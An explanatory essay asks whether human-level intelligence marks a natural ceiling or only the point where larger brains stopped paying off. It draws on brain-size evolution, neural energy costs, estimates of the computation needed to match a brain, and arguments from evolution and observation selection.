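# Is human-level intelligence a natural ceiling, or only the point where larger brains stopped paying?

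## What would it mean for human intelligence to be a ceiling?

Human intelligence depends on a brain that roughly tripled in size over about three million years and then stopped growing. *Australopithecus*, an early upright-walking relative of ours, had a brain of about 450 cubic centimetres, similar to a living great ape's, while *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals both reached about 1,350 to 1,500, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*. The increase is fourfold over seven million years if counted from the earliest hominins, the members of the human lineage after it split from that of chimpanzees. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* puts the peak in the late Palaeolithic, the last part of the Old Stone Age, at a mean of 1,499 millilitres, with some shrinkage since. The halt is even more surprising because growth had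 been speeding up. *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization* (Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) found that brains enlarged within species, and faster in the more recent ones.

People draw opposite lessons from this history. Some think brains stopped growing because evolution had pushed intelligence about as far as it will go. Others think they stopped when the extra food a bigger brain needed, or the danger it added to births, began to outweigh its benefits. If so, the halt reflects the circumstances of one family of primates and is very little evidence about intelligence itself. The disagreement is partly about evidence, but a good part of it arises because people use the word "limit" for at least four different claims.

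### Four kinds of limit

A *hard ceiling* is a level of intelligence that no further investment of any kind could exceed, whether in size, materials or arrangement. A *design limit* is the most that one kind of system, such as a primate brain built of neurons, can reach without a change of plan. *Diminishing returns* set in when each further unit of investment still adds something, but less than the unit before. A *fitness optimum* is the value of a trait at which a little more would cost as much reproductive success as it brings. (Fitness, in biology, is expected reproductive success: how many surviving descendants a trait tends to leave.)

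Air travel shows how returns can diminish without reaching a ceiling. Airliners now cruise at about 480 to 510 knots, while the Boeing 707 of the 1960s cruised at 525. The aeronautics professor Mark Drela, quoted in MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, gives fuel economy as the main reason. Drag rises roughly with the square of speed, so, as Slate works out, flying 10 per cent faster takes 21 per cent more energy. Doubling the energy used per mile adds 41 per cent of the original speed, a third equal amount of energy adds 32 per cent, and a fourth adds 27. On this rule alone, the gains keep shrinking but never reach zero, so there is no ceiling.

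Airlines choose a cruising speed at which the fuel for one more knot costs about as much as the time it saves. This optimum shifts with the price of fuel, even if nothing changes in what aircraft can do. Aircraft also have design limits. An airliner with large front fans, built to cruise below the speed of sound, could not cruise at twice that speed even if fuel were free. Concorde could because it had a different design, and supersonic flight remained possible after it was withdrawn from service. The hard ceiling in this example is the speed of light, which limits every vehicle but is far too high to affect airline speeds. Cruising speeds have stayed flat for fifty years because of airline economics, so they don't show that aircraft have reached the greatest speed possible.

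Brains add a complication because extra tissue has to make an animal more intelligent, and the extra intelligence then has to help it leave more descendants. Returns might diminish at either step. Bigger brains might stop making animals much more intelligent, or they might keep doing so while the added intelligence no longer led to many more descendants. Selection for bigger brains could stop even without diminishing returns, if each added gram brought the same benefit as the last but had greater drawbacks.

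The three limits have a fixed order. Selection does not favor building an energy-hungry brain past the point where the design stops improving, so the intelligence found at a fitness optimum can be at most what the design allows, and no design can pass a hard ceiling. The design limit and the hard ceiling are therefore at least as high as human intelligence, but the halt in brain growth alone cannot show how far above it they lie, if they lie above it at all.

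### Intelligence and the human level

Human-level intelligence means the ability to learn, reason and solve problems across as wide a range of tasks as a typical adult human can. The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, similarly uses "intelligence" for a loose cluster of abilities that includes planning, learning, communicating, deducing and remembering. In his sense, being more intelligent than humans means being better than them at abilities like these.

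Carlsmith grants that intelligence in this sense has many dimensions, but he thinks minds can still be compared, just as a mansion can be a better place to live than a shack even though houses differ in many ways. This reply works well when one mind beats another at nearly everything. It helps much less when each is better at different things, as with two decent houses where one has a garden and the other is closer to the station, and some comparisons between species look more like that. Werbos and Wack (2026) decline to rank cognition at all in *Beyond scaling*, a speculative paper on the architecture of mammalian brains. They cite Ayumu, a chimpanzee that beat untrained human adults at remembering sequences of numbers, and they suspect that humans look supreme partly because the tests draw on writing and arithmetic, which humans invented. They also point out that average IQ rose by about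 30 points over the twentieth century while the brain did not biologically change. The abilities those tests measure therefore depend on schooling and culture as well as on the brain, so "a typical adult" is not quite a fixed standard.

A single scale running from mouse to human and beyond is thus a simplification. It does little harm when the question is whether a mind could be better than ours at everything, but it misleads when people treat the human level as a single line to cross, since a mind could surpass us at memory and fall well short at planning. One ability might also be close to its design limit while another could still improve a lot.

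### The brain in figures

An adult human brain weighs about 1.4 kilograms and is usually said to contain 86 billion neurons, its signalling cells. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, the mathematician Goriely (2024) traced that figure to a study of four brains, all from men aged between 50 and 71. He calculated that, with so small a sample, the true average could lie anywhere from about 73 to 99 billion. The only other count he could find that used the same method covered five elderly women and implies an average between 61 and 73 billion, a gap that nobody has clearly explained. The women's brains ranged from 1,014 to 1,403 grams, and the lightest had 72 billion neurons, almost the highest count of the five. Five brains are too few to establish a rule, but they give reason for caution about inferring the number of neurons from a brain's weight. According to *The uniqueness of the human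 brain*, about 16 billion of the usual 86 billion neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet.

A neuron sends signals along an axon, a long fibre that branches at its end and meets other cells at contact points called synapses. Thicker axons carry signals faster, as Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* explains, and so do axons wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation. Grey matter, where most of the computing happens, consists mostly of cell bodies and their local connections. White matter consists mostly of the long axons that connect distant regions. Hofman's *Evolution of the human brain* (2014) reports that white matter takes up 9 per cent of the brain in the pygmy marmoset, a tiny monkey, and about 35 per cent in humans. Much of the argument about the limits of neurons starts from the fact that wiring takes up a larger share of larger primate brains.

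Estimates of the brain's power use range from 12 to 20 watts. *The Natural Science Underlying Big History* gives about 20 watts, or 400 kilocalories a day, Hofman gives 15, and *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* gives 12. Estimates of the brain's share of the body's energy use agree more closely. By the figures in *Synapses*, the brain of an average 70-kilogram adult at rest takes about 49 of the 250 millilitres of oxygen that the body uses each minute. That is about 20 per cent of the total, although the brain makes up only 2 per cent of body weight. In newborns, the brain accounts for 65 per cent of the body's energy use, according to Scientific American.

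Other animals' brains use a smaller share of the body's energy than ours do. *From a Demand-Based to a Supply-Limited Framework of Brain Metabolism* puts the share at 8 per cent in mice and 13 per cent in monkeys, although the brain accounts for 2 to 3 per cent of body mass in mice, monkeys and humans alike. The number of neurons seems to explain much of a brain's energy use. Herculano-Houzel (2011), in *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron*, compared six species of rodents and primates, including humans, and found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40 per cent, so a brain's total consumption rises roughly in step with its neuron count. *The restless brain* reports that changes in brain activity often add less than 5 per cent to the resting rate, so an animal with a large brain has to fuel it day and night, whether or not it has anything difficult to think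 about.

### How selection settles the size of a brain

Natural selection favours gene variants for slightly larger brains only if their carriers leave more surviving offspring than others in the population. Intelligence therefore matters to selection only through its effect on the number of surviving offspring. *Selection for brain size impairs innate, but not adaptive immune responses* points out that an animal's resources are finite, so whatever goes into one trait leaves less for the rest. Suppose B(s) is the reproductive benefit of a brain of size s, and C(s) is the reproductive loss it causes. Selection enlarges the brain as long as the next gram adds more to B than to C, and stops where B′(s) = C′(s). The benefit may still be rising at that point, but the loss is rising just as fast. Richer food or a harder environment changes these curves and can move the stopping point up or down.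 *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* observes that energy demands can outweigh the cognitive benefits and even favour smaller brains.

In an experiment on guppies, small freshwater fish, larger brains came with both a benefit and drawbacks. In *The benefit of evolving a larger brain*, Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues (2013) bred some lines for large brains relative to body size and others for small ones, with three separate populations of each. After two generations, they trained females to find food beside a card with a particular number of symbols, either two or four, and then tested which card the fish swam to when there was no food. The large-brained females did better, but the large-brained fish also grew smaller guts and produced fewer offspring.

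Healy and Rowe suggested, among other objections to the learning result, that the small-brained fish might not have eaten during the trials and so never had the chance to learn what the cards meant. Kotrschal and colleagues replied that the fish got no other food and all of them ate every day, which answers the objection fairly well. They added that a separate experiment had found no significant difference in willingness to feed, but its sample of 24 was too small to rule out a modest one. In any case, the objection concerns the benefits of larger brains and doesn't affect the findings that larger-brained fish had smaller guts and fewer offspring.

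### Who holds which view

Hardly anyone defends a hard ceiling at the human level. Roli and co-authors may come closest; *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* cites them as holding that artificial superintelligence is impossible in principle, and disagrees. Hofman argues for a design limit. In his model, a brain on the primate plan would reach its greatest processing capacity at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, two to three times the present human size. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian told Scientific American that they expect diminishing returns. Biologists who study brain size ordinarily assume a fitness optimum, and *Positive genetic correlation between brain size and sexual traits in male guppies* describes the general idea behind the field's theory as a balance between cognitive benefits and energy use. Thomas Hills and Ralph Hertwig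 apply the same reasoning to human cognition in work that the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?* summarises, with height as the comparison: being eight feet tall might be nice, but most hearts could not pump blood that high. Carlsmith thinks human abilities are "nowhere near any sort of hard limit".

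## What does the human brain prove is possible?

An existence proof shows that something is possible by pointing to an instance of it. For human-level intelligence the instance is any healthy adult, and the argument is short:

1. Human brains are physical systems.
2. Some human brains have human-level intelligence.
3. So a physical system that weighs about 1.4 kilograms, takes up less than a litre and a half and runs on about 20 watts can have human-level intelligence.

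The second premise is true by definition, since the typical adult sets the standard, so a critic has to attack the first. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, defends it by arguing that every organ of the body appears to be a machine, a complex system of law-governed parts, and that the brain is no exception. To deny this, someone would have to hold that a nonphysical mind affects the brain and changes what people do. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this stronger kind, though he doesn't consider the question entirely settled. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, borrows another reply from Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett, which is that if researchers found a nonphysical event that made a physical difference, they would probably conclude they had discovered a new kind of physical event.

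Human-level intelligence needs no more mass, volume or power than a human brain does, because a brain already achieves it. The same reasoning puts an upper bound on the computation required, once someone has estimated how much would match a brain. The brain doesn't show how far below these bounds the true minimums lie. Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, compares this problem to planning a brick bridge next to an old one. Counting the old bridge's bricks might show that 100,000 are enough, but not how few a clever builder could use.

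The argument also doesn't show that people can build such a system. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet as of Carlsmith's 2020 review, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of contexts. The premises also don't establish when such a system could be built, or whether it could be made from a different material than brains are.

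A further gap is how much computation and energy learning takes. Training a system usually takes far more computation than running it afterwards. According to figures Carlsmith cites, the image-recognition network ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ arithmetic operations to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. Human learning seems to need little energy by comparison, since a brain running at 20 watts for twenty years uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. But a newborn's brain already has a layout that natural selection shaped over hundreds of millions of years. The 3,500 kilowatt-hours are therefore an upper bound only for a system that starts where a newborn starts, and nobody can yet specify that starting point.

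### What Moravec and Chalmers claimed

The best-known statements of the argument go further than these premises allow. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1976 compared intelligence to heavier-than-air flight because birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible before people managed it. Moravec also argued that since evolution had produced several kinds of intelligent animal under tight constraints, people could be very confident of doing the same soon. But birds were poor evidence of how soon people would fly, since people had watched them for thousands of years before anyone flew.

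The forecast drew immediate objections. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), filed under the initials of the computer scientist John McCarthy, doubts that the AI ideas of the time would be enough even with a billion times the processing power then available, a thousand times more than Moravec considered necessary. It also accepts that 1976 computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough, so the dispute was about how to program such a machine, not whether one was possible.

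Chalmers sets out the reasoning more carefully in what he calls the emulation argument. Its premises are that the brain is a machine, that people will before long be able to simulate its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that if they do, there will be human-level AI. He concludes that human-level AI will arrive before long, "absent defeaters". Only the first premise is part of the existence proof. The second is a prediction about technology, which he bases on the general progress of science and the claim that physical processes can be simulated as closely as one likes. He also allows "before long" to mean within centuries, so his forecast is much more modest than Moravec's.

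Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers present the argument and complained on the blog Rationally Speaking (2009) that the clause about defeaters made it empty. Asked what a defeater was, Chalmers had apparently answered that it was more or less anything that people or nature could throw at the development of AI. The argument then amounts to the claim that AI will come unless something stops it. This was a fair criticism of the talk, but in the published paper Chalmers defines a defeater more narrowly, as something that stops intelligent systems from using a capacity they already have, such as a disaster, a lack of interest or deliberate prevention. He can therefore no longer count the problem being too hard as a defeater.

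### How much computation is enough?

The amount of computation a brain does has to be estimated. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating how much computing power would be enough to do any cognitive task that a brain can do, given the right software. He expressed his results in FLOP/s, the number of basic arithmetic operations that a computer performs each second.

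Carlsmith puts most weight on the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to simulate the brain's signals. Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses, called spikes. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and Carlsmith thinks the average neuron fires between once every ten seconds and once a second, so between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ spikes reach a synapse each second. He allows 1 to 100 operations for each spike that reaches a synapse. A simple model needs about one, and the rest is a margin for complications. Working out when each of the 10¹¹ neurons should fire takes another 100 to 1,000,000 operations per neuron per second, depending on the detail of the model. Each of these two totals is between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith expects learning to fit in the same range. He doubts that the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that diffuse between cells, would add much,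 mostly because they are slower, less precise or rarer.

The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up to the whole brain. Moravec (1998) used the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement at one point in an image. The retina covers a million points ten times a second, so matching it takes 100 × 10⁶ × 10, or 10⁹ instructions per second. Since the brain is about 100,000 times as large, Moravec arrived at 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He had earlier scaled by the number of neurons and got 10¹³ (*Robot Predictions Evolution*), so the choice of scale alone changed the answer tenfold.

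Carlsmith objects that the retina does much more than find edges. For example, it can anticipate motion and adapt to different lighting. Neural networks that predict the retina's output more accurately suggest 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone. He also made an estimate from the visual cortex, starting with an image classifier that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to label ten pictures a second. Scaling that up required what he calls "very made-up" guesses about how much of the visual cortex does comparable work and how much more computation the classifier would need to match people fully.

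The limit method relies on Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At that minimum, the brain's 20 watts could erase about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. Ordinary digital arithmetic erases bits, so even an ideal digital computer could not do more operations per second than that on the same power. The method could fail for brains because they may not work by operations of this kind, and in theory a system can carry out complicated computations while erasing very few bits. Carlsmith still thinks it unlikely that matching a brain takes more than 7 × 10²¹ operations a second, partly because several experts were confident that it doesn't.

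The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Carlsmith mentions two attempts without vetting either. Paul Christiano, then an adviser to Carlsmith's employer, judged the brain's communication to be no better than a V100's, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020. The research group AI Impacts counted each spike that crosses a synapse as one step through a network, then multiplied the brain's steps per second by 500 to 600, the number of FLOP/s that supercomputers have for each step per second.

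| Method | Starting point | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Spikes, synapses and neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional | Moravec's figure for the retina, with a range of scales | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Functional | Image classifiers and the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | Energy needed to erase bits | At most 7 × 10²¹ |
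| Communication | Comparison with a V100 | 10¹⁴ or less |
| Communication | Steps through a network | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain, and he gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. Much of this wide range comes from experts' different starting assumptions. Some default to a simple model of the neuron that has had some success, while others assume that all of the cell's chemistry matters until shown otherwise. Too little is known about what most neural circuits do for either side to easily persuade the other. Carlsmith also admits that the people he interviewed may have leaned towards low figures, while one detailed neural-network model of a single neuron could imply about 10²¹ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

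Later doubts about the number of neurons, such as Goriely's, barely affect the mechanistic estimate, because it uses a rounded count of 100 billion neurons and its range spans a factor of 10,000.

Whichever estimate is right, hardware has not been a good guide to when human-level AI would arrive. Moravec's hardware forecast held up. He had predicted that a $10,000 computer would perform 10¹³ operations a second by about 2020 or 2030, and by 2020 a V100 could do up to 10¹⁴. But Carlsmith warned that year that having enough FLOP/s to run a mind would not by itself produce one anytime soon, because someone still has to create the software and pay for the training.

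### How small can a human-level brain be?

Some people of normal or high ability have unusually small brains, which shows that human-level intelligence can fit in less tissue than an average brain contains. Scientific American's *Does Brain Size Matter?* reports that the brain of Anatole France, who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in 1921, weighed 1,017 grams. The Russian novelist Ivan Turgenev's weighed 2,021 grams, almost twice as much. France's brain was weighed after he died at 80, and brains shrink in old age, so it was probably heavier when he wrote his best-known books.

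Scans of living people support the same conclusion without that problem. In one study of 46 adults, women's brains ranged from 975 to 1,398 cubic centimetres and men's from 1,053 to 1,499. Brain tissue is slightly denser than water, so the smallest of these weighed just over a kilogram. Finding a brain about as light as the novelist's in such a small sample suggests that the novelist was not a rare exception.

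A kilogram is therefore enough, which lowers the bound on mass by about a quarter. The bound on the number of neurons probably falls by much less, because the lightest of the five women's brains that Goriely discusses weighed about a kilogram but had nearly the highest neuron count. If energy use follows the number of neurons, as Herculano-Houzel found across species, a brain like that may need nearly as much power as a heavier one. Scientific American reports that the neocortex, which handles most perception, language and reasoning, has about 23 billion neurons in men and 19 billion in women, yet their average IQ is the same. These counts are higher than the 16 billion given earlier for the cerebral cortex, but only the difference between the sexes matters here. So a group can have about 17 per cent fewer neurons in this region and the same average score.

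Some extinct hominins had far smaller brains than ours, and birds have more neurons per gram of brain, but neither is a clear case of human-level intelligence in a smaller brain.

### The argument from evolution

In Chalmers's version of the evolutionary argument, evolution produced human-level intelligence, so people can probably do it too before long. Engineers have foresight and an understanding of what they are making, which evolution lacked. This argument is more ambitious than the existence proof because it is meant to show that intelligence is both possible and fairly easy to find.

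Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two versions of the argument that engineers can create human-level intelligence because evolution did. One, the argument from problem difficulty, is that if a blind search found intelligence without extraordinary luck, the problem can't be extremely hard, so engineers should be able to solve it. They point out that this version needs independent evidence that engineers are good at such problems. Anyone already optimistic enough about engineers hardly needs evolution as a premise, because engineers might then solve even problems that are extremely hard for a blind search.

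The other way is to rerun evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing power this would take by counting neurons. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at a time, and if each has 10⁵ neurons, like a fruit fly, together they have 10²⁴. Allowing ten times that for all other animals gives 10²⁵. Simulating that many neurons through a billion years of evolution in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s, depending on the detail of the neuron model. The low end looks like a slip, since the simplest model they mention uses about one operation per neuron per second, and 10²⁵ neurons sped up a billionfold come to 10³⁴. The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10¹⁶. Computers were then improving tenfold every 6.7 years, so a century of progress at that rate would reach about 10³¹, still short of the corrected low end.

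An engineer could skip much of this work. Evolution selected heavily for immune systems and other traits that have little to do with thinking, while an artificial search could select for reasoning directly. Shulman and Bostrom think such shortcuts might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, but they find no good basis for choosing among these figures. Because the plan to rerun evolution depends on this unknown saving, they fall back on the argument from problem difficulty.

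### Observers always find a success

Both forms of the evolutionary argument assume that evolution produced intelligence without extraordinary luck. Shulman and Bostrom explain why the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth is weaker evidence for this than it looks. Human-level intelligence might evolve on most planets with life, or on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In either case, the people on a planet where it did evolve would look back and find that evolution had produced them. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

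How much our own existence can tell us then depends on an unsettled question about probability. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You wake up and find that you are in one of the first ten rooms. Under the *self-sampling assumption*, you should reason as if you were a random pick from all the observers who exist. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms under heads and had a 1 in 100 chance under tails, so heads now has a probability of 100/101. The *self-indication assumption* adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers, so before you see your room number, tails is a hundred times likelier than heads. Learning that you are in one of the first ten rooms cancels this advantage exactly, which leaves even odds.

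The self-indication assumption comes close to guaranteeing the evolutionary argument's missing premise. If intelligence evolves easily, there should be vastly more observers like us, so the assumption favors that hypothesis by a factor of up to 10¹⁰⁰⁰ before we consider any biological evidence. Shulman and Bostrom note that even if the ordinary evidence made hard intelligence a trillion trillion times likelier, someone who used this rule should still bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence evolves easily. The rule produces this confidence from almost no observation. If we start with any nonzero chance that the world contains infinitely many observers like us, the rule also makes that certain. Readers who find these results hard to accept will want evidence from biology, which is available under self-sampling.

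Evidence about how hard intelligence is to evolve has to come from things that observers did not need in order to exist. Our ancestors had to evolve whatever human intelligence requires, but other branches of the tree of life did not have to evolve the same abilities. If those abilities appeared there anyway, they were probably not very hard to evolve. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses went on to evolve large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants are another example. Moravec put great weight on such examples. His early essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent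 Machines and Our Future* describes a few controlled experiments that indicated rapid learning in octopuses and their relatives.

This is good evidence that the step from a simple nervous system to a crow's or an octopus's did not take extraordinary luck. But all these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and neurons evolved only once, so evolving neurons may have taken such luck. The evidence also doesn't cover the step from there to human-level intelligence, which no animal outside our lineage has reached. An octopus's brain might work in a way that can't be extended any further, much as a chess program can beat people at chess but is no use for other tasks. Shulman lists three remaining possibilities in a set of slides: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily; the step up from chimpanzees, crows and octopuses is hard; or the common ancestor had, by luck, a brain plan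 that was unusually easy to extend. The absence of a second human-level species doesn't settle which is right, because the first such species tends to take over the niche and drive its rivals extinct, as people have done.

Timing offers another clue. The economist Robin Hanson imagined people who each have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error, where we hear only from those who succeed. Those people spend about the same time on each hard lock, however hard it is. Even a lock that would take a million years on average takes them only about a fifth of an hour, because anyone who needed much longer ran out of time. The time they have left at the end is also about as long as they spent on each hard lock. If little time is left, there may have been many hard locks, and if much is left, there were probably few.

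A hard step is one expected to take longer than the Earth's whole habitable period. The chance of completing n such steps within time t is proportional to tⁿ. Life has had about 4.5 billion years, and the planet may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion. Among planets that complete seven hard steps in their habitable period, the share that finish as early as ours did is (4.5/5.6)⁷, or about 22 per cent, close to the 21 per cent that Hanson calculated. With twenty steps, it would be about 1 per cent. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and under this model, very likely at most one occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

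Shulman and Bostrom take this as moderate support for the evolutionary argument, and it does rule out a long run of lucky breaks. But the lock-picking case also shows that timing can limit the number of hard steps without limiting their difficulty, and a single 1-in-10¹⁰⁰⁰ step would be enough to defeat the argument. The existence proof avoids this problem because brains already exist, and people can study them without repeating the luck that produced them.

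### Living tissue, bodies and culture

Some critics think a mind needs something that the brain has and a machine would lack. The existence proof doesn't contradict them, since its only examples are made of living tissue. To extend the proof to other materials, one has to argue that they can reproduce what the tissue contributes.

Chalmers sorts the philosophers who doubt this into two groups. J. R. Lucas, Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus held, for different reasons, that human thought goes beyond what a computer can do. Chalmers replies that an artificial mind need not be a computer of the usual kind. Penrose, for example, thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm captures, but he accepts that these are mechanical, so he has given no reason why engineers could not build something that uses them too. John Searle and Ned Block held that even a perfect emulation of a brain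 might have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour. This report also defines human-level intelligence by what a system can do, so the same reply works here, though it leaves open whether the system would understand or feel anything.

Fox offers a more general reason to think the brain's material is not essential. According to the physical Church–Turing thesis, a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can compute any function that a physical system can compute. Nobody has proved the thesis, though Fox argues that current physics strongly supports it. Even if it is true, an ordinary computer may need exponentially more steps, so living tissue could be far more efficient at some part of thinking without being indispensable. To show that living tissue is indispensable, someone would have to name something it does for thinking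 that no other material could do, however inefficiently.

Evolution offers some support for the objection about bodies. Moravec (1980), in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World*, observed that, with few exceptions, the only natural systems with abilities like those AI researchers want are large mobile animals, and he concluded that roving robots were on the direct path to human equivalence. If he was right, the existence proof should count the body as well as the brain. By the figures in the previous section, an average adult weighs 70 kilograms and uses about 100 watts at rest, so including the body raises the bound on mass fiftyfold and the bound on power fivefold. Human-level intelligence would still fit in something the size of a person. Needing a body could matter much more to how long such intelligence takes to develop. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that if designers had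 to evolve minds in real robots, at the speed of the physical world, important stages might take millions of years. They doubt that this would be necessary, because a search environment designed for reasoning could work better than a copy of nature.

Culture is harder to measure in kilograms and watts. The typical adult who sets the human level grew up among other people, learned a language from them and probably went to school. Someone who grew up without any of this would do much worse at most of the tasks in question, so a brain's 20 watts don't account for everything an adult's abilities depend on. But culture shapes a mind mainly while it is developing. An adult stranded alone on an island can still reason, plan and learn new things without needing more food than before. Counting culture therefore raises the upper bound on the resources needed to produce a human-level mind, perhaps enormously,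 but barely changes the bound on those needed to run one. It also gives no reason to think that the mind has to be biological, because much of what people have learned is in writing, and a machine could learn from the same books.

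## Why would natural selection stop short of the greatest possible intelligence?

The earlier condition for when brains stop growing, B′(s) = C′(s), treats the benefit of a larger brain as a single quantity. A fuller formula for fitness separates the intelligence that tissue adds from the offspring that intelligence adds:

W(s) = B(I(s)) − C(s)

Here W(s) is the fitness of an animal with a brain of size s, I(s) is the intelligence that brain produces, and B now depends on that intelligence instead of directly on size. C(s) is still the reproductive cost. The next gram adds I′(s) units of intelligence, and each of those units adds B′(I) units of fitness, so the benefit of the gram is the product of the two. Growth stops where that product has fallen to the cost of the gram:

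B′(I) × I′(s) = C′(s)

Brains can therefore stop growing because more tissue adds little intelligence, because more intelligence adds few offspring, or because more tissue reduces survival or reproduction too much. Only the first reason involves a limit on intelligence, and that limit applies only to adding more of the same tissue, since a better arrangement of the tissue might still increase intelligence.

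### A brain that stops at 1.4 kilograms

Suppose that intelligence is the natural logarithm of brain size in kilograms, I = ln s. Each doubling of the brain then adds the same amount of intelligence, so returns diminish but intelligence has no maximum. Suppose also that each unit of intelligence adds 1.4 units of fitness and each kilogram of tissue costs one unit. Fitness is then

W = 1.4 ln s − s

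The slope of this curve is 1.4/s − 1, which is positive below 1.4 kilograms and negative above. Selection would enlarge the brain to 1.4 kilograms and keep it there, even though a heavier brain would be more intelligent. If food became easier to find and each kilogram of brain reduced fitness by half as much, the slope would be 1.4/s − 0.5 and the peak would move to 2.8 kilograms. These numbers are illustrative, and the peak matches the mass of a human brain only because the formula sets the benefit of intelligence at 1.4.

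Quite different assumptions lead to the same stopping point:

| Why growth stops | Intelligence | Benefit | Cost | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each kilogram adds less intelligence than the last | I = ln s | 1.4 × I | s | 1.4 ln s − s |
| Each unit of intelligence adds fewer offspring than the last | I = s | 1.4 × ln I | s | 1.4 ln s − s |
| Each kilogram costs more than the last | I = s | 2.8 × I | s² | 2.8s − s² |

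All three brains stop at 1.4 kilograms. The top two rows have the same fitness curve, so a biologist who knew exactly how fitness depends on brain size still couldn't tell whether the returns were diminishing in intelligence or in offspring without measuring intelligence separately.

Brain growth could also stop at 1.4 kilograms because of a true design limit. If intelligence followed ln s up to that size and then stayed flat, a larger brain would reduce fitness without adding intelligence. If each gram of brain reduced fitness by half as much, all three brains in the table would double in size, but this one would stay at 1.4 kilograms. How brain size responds to such a change is therefore better evidence about a design limit than the fact that brains stopped growing.

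### Why haven't we already evolved to be smarter?

In *The Wisdom of Nature*, Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) suggest testing any proposal for improving human beings, such as a drug for better memory, with a question they call the *evolutionary optimality challenge*: if the change would be an improvement, why have we not already evolved it? They compare evolution to a great engineer, whose work an amateur should hesitate to alter without understanding the reasons for its design. For intelligence, a good answer explains how people could be smarter than they are even though natural selection has worked on their brains for millions of years.

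They accept three kinds of answer. *Changed trade-offs* are costs or benefits that differ now from when the trait evolved, which alters B or C in the formula. *Value discordance* is a gap between what increases fitness and what people want, since people may care about I while selection acts on W. *Evolutionary restrictions* are obstacles that kept selection from reaching a change that would have increased fitness, which leaves a species below the highest possible W.

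Changed trade-offs are the easiest answer to apply to brain size. For hunter-gatherers, a larger brain meant more food to find and a more dangerous birth, and Bostrom and Sandberg point out that plentiful food and caesarean sections have eased both problems. The brain could instead have grown for longer after birth, but that would have meant a longer childhood, which was much riskier then than it is today. A treatment that moderately increased brain growth before or after birth could therefore have been harmful in the past but beneficial now. This removes one reason to expect such a treatment to fail, but it doesn't show that anyone could make one that works.

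Demands on the mind have changed as well. Writing is only about 5,500 years old, and Bostrom and Sandberg report that hunter-gatherers seem to have had no need to count past five or ten. There has been little selection for reading or formal mathematics as such, so Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, suggest that fairly minor changes to the brain might greatly improve both. The improvement could be worthwhile even if it left less of the cortex for smell or for navigating by landmarks. They make a similar suggestion about attention, because becoming absorbed in one thing for hours was dangerous for someone who had to watch for predators but isn't for an office worker. These are plausible guesses about where to look, but Bostrom and colleagues don't identify a genetic change that would produce either improvement.

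This kind of answer depends on knowing which drawback stopped the trait from evolving further. Drugs such as modafinil keep people awake, and if sleep only saved energy, people with plenty of food could safely sleep less. But sleep has other functions, which researchers still understand poorly, and food can't replace those. Similarly, if brains stopped getting larger because they needed too much food, plentiful food has removed that obstacle. But if larger brains were harder to wire or more prone to disorder, the obstacle remains.

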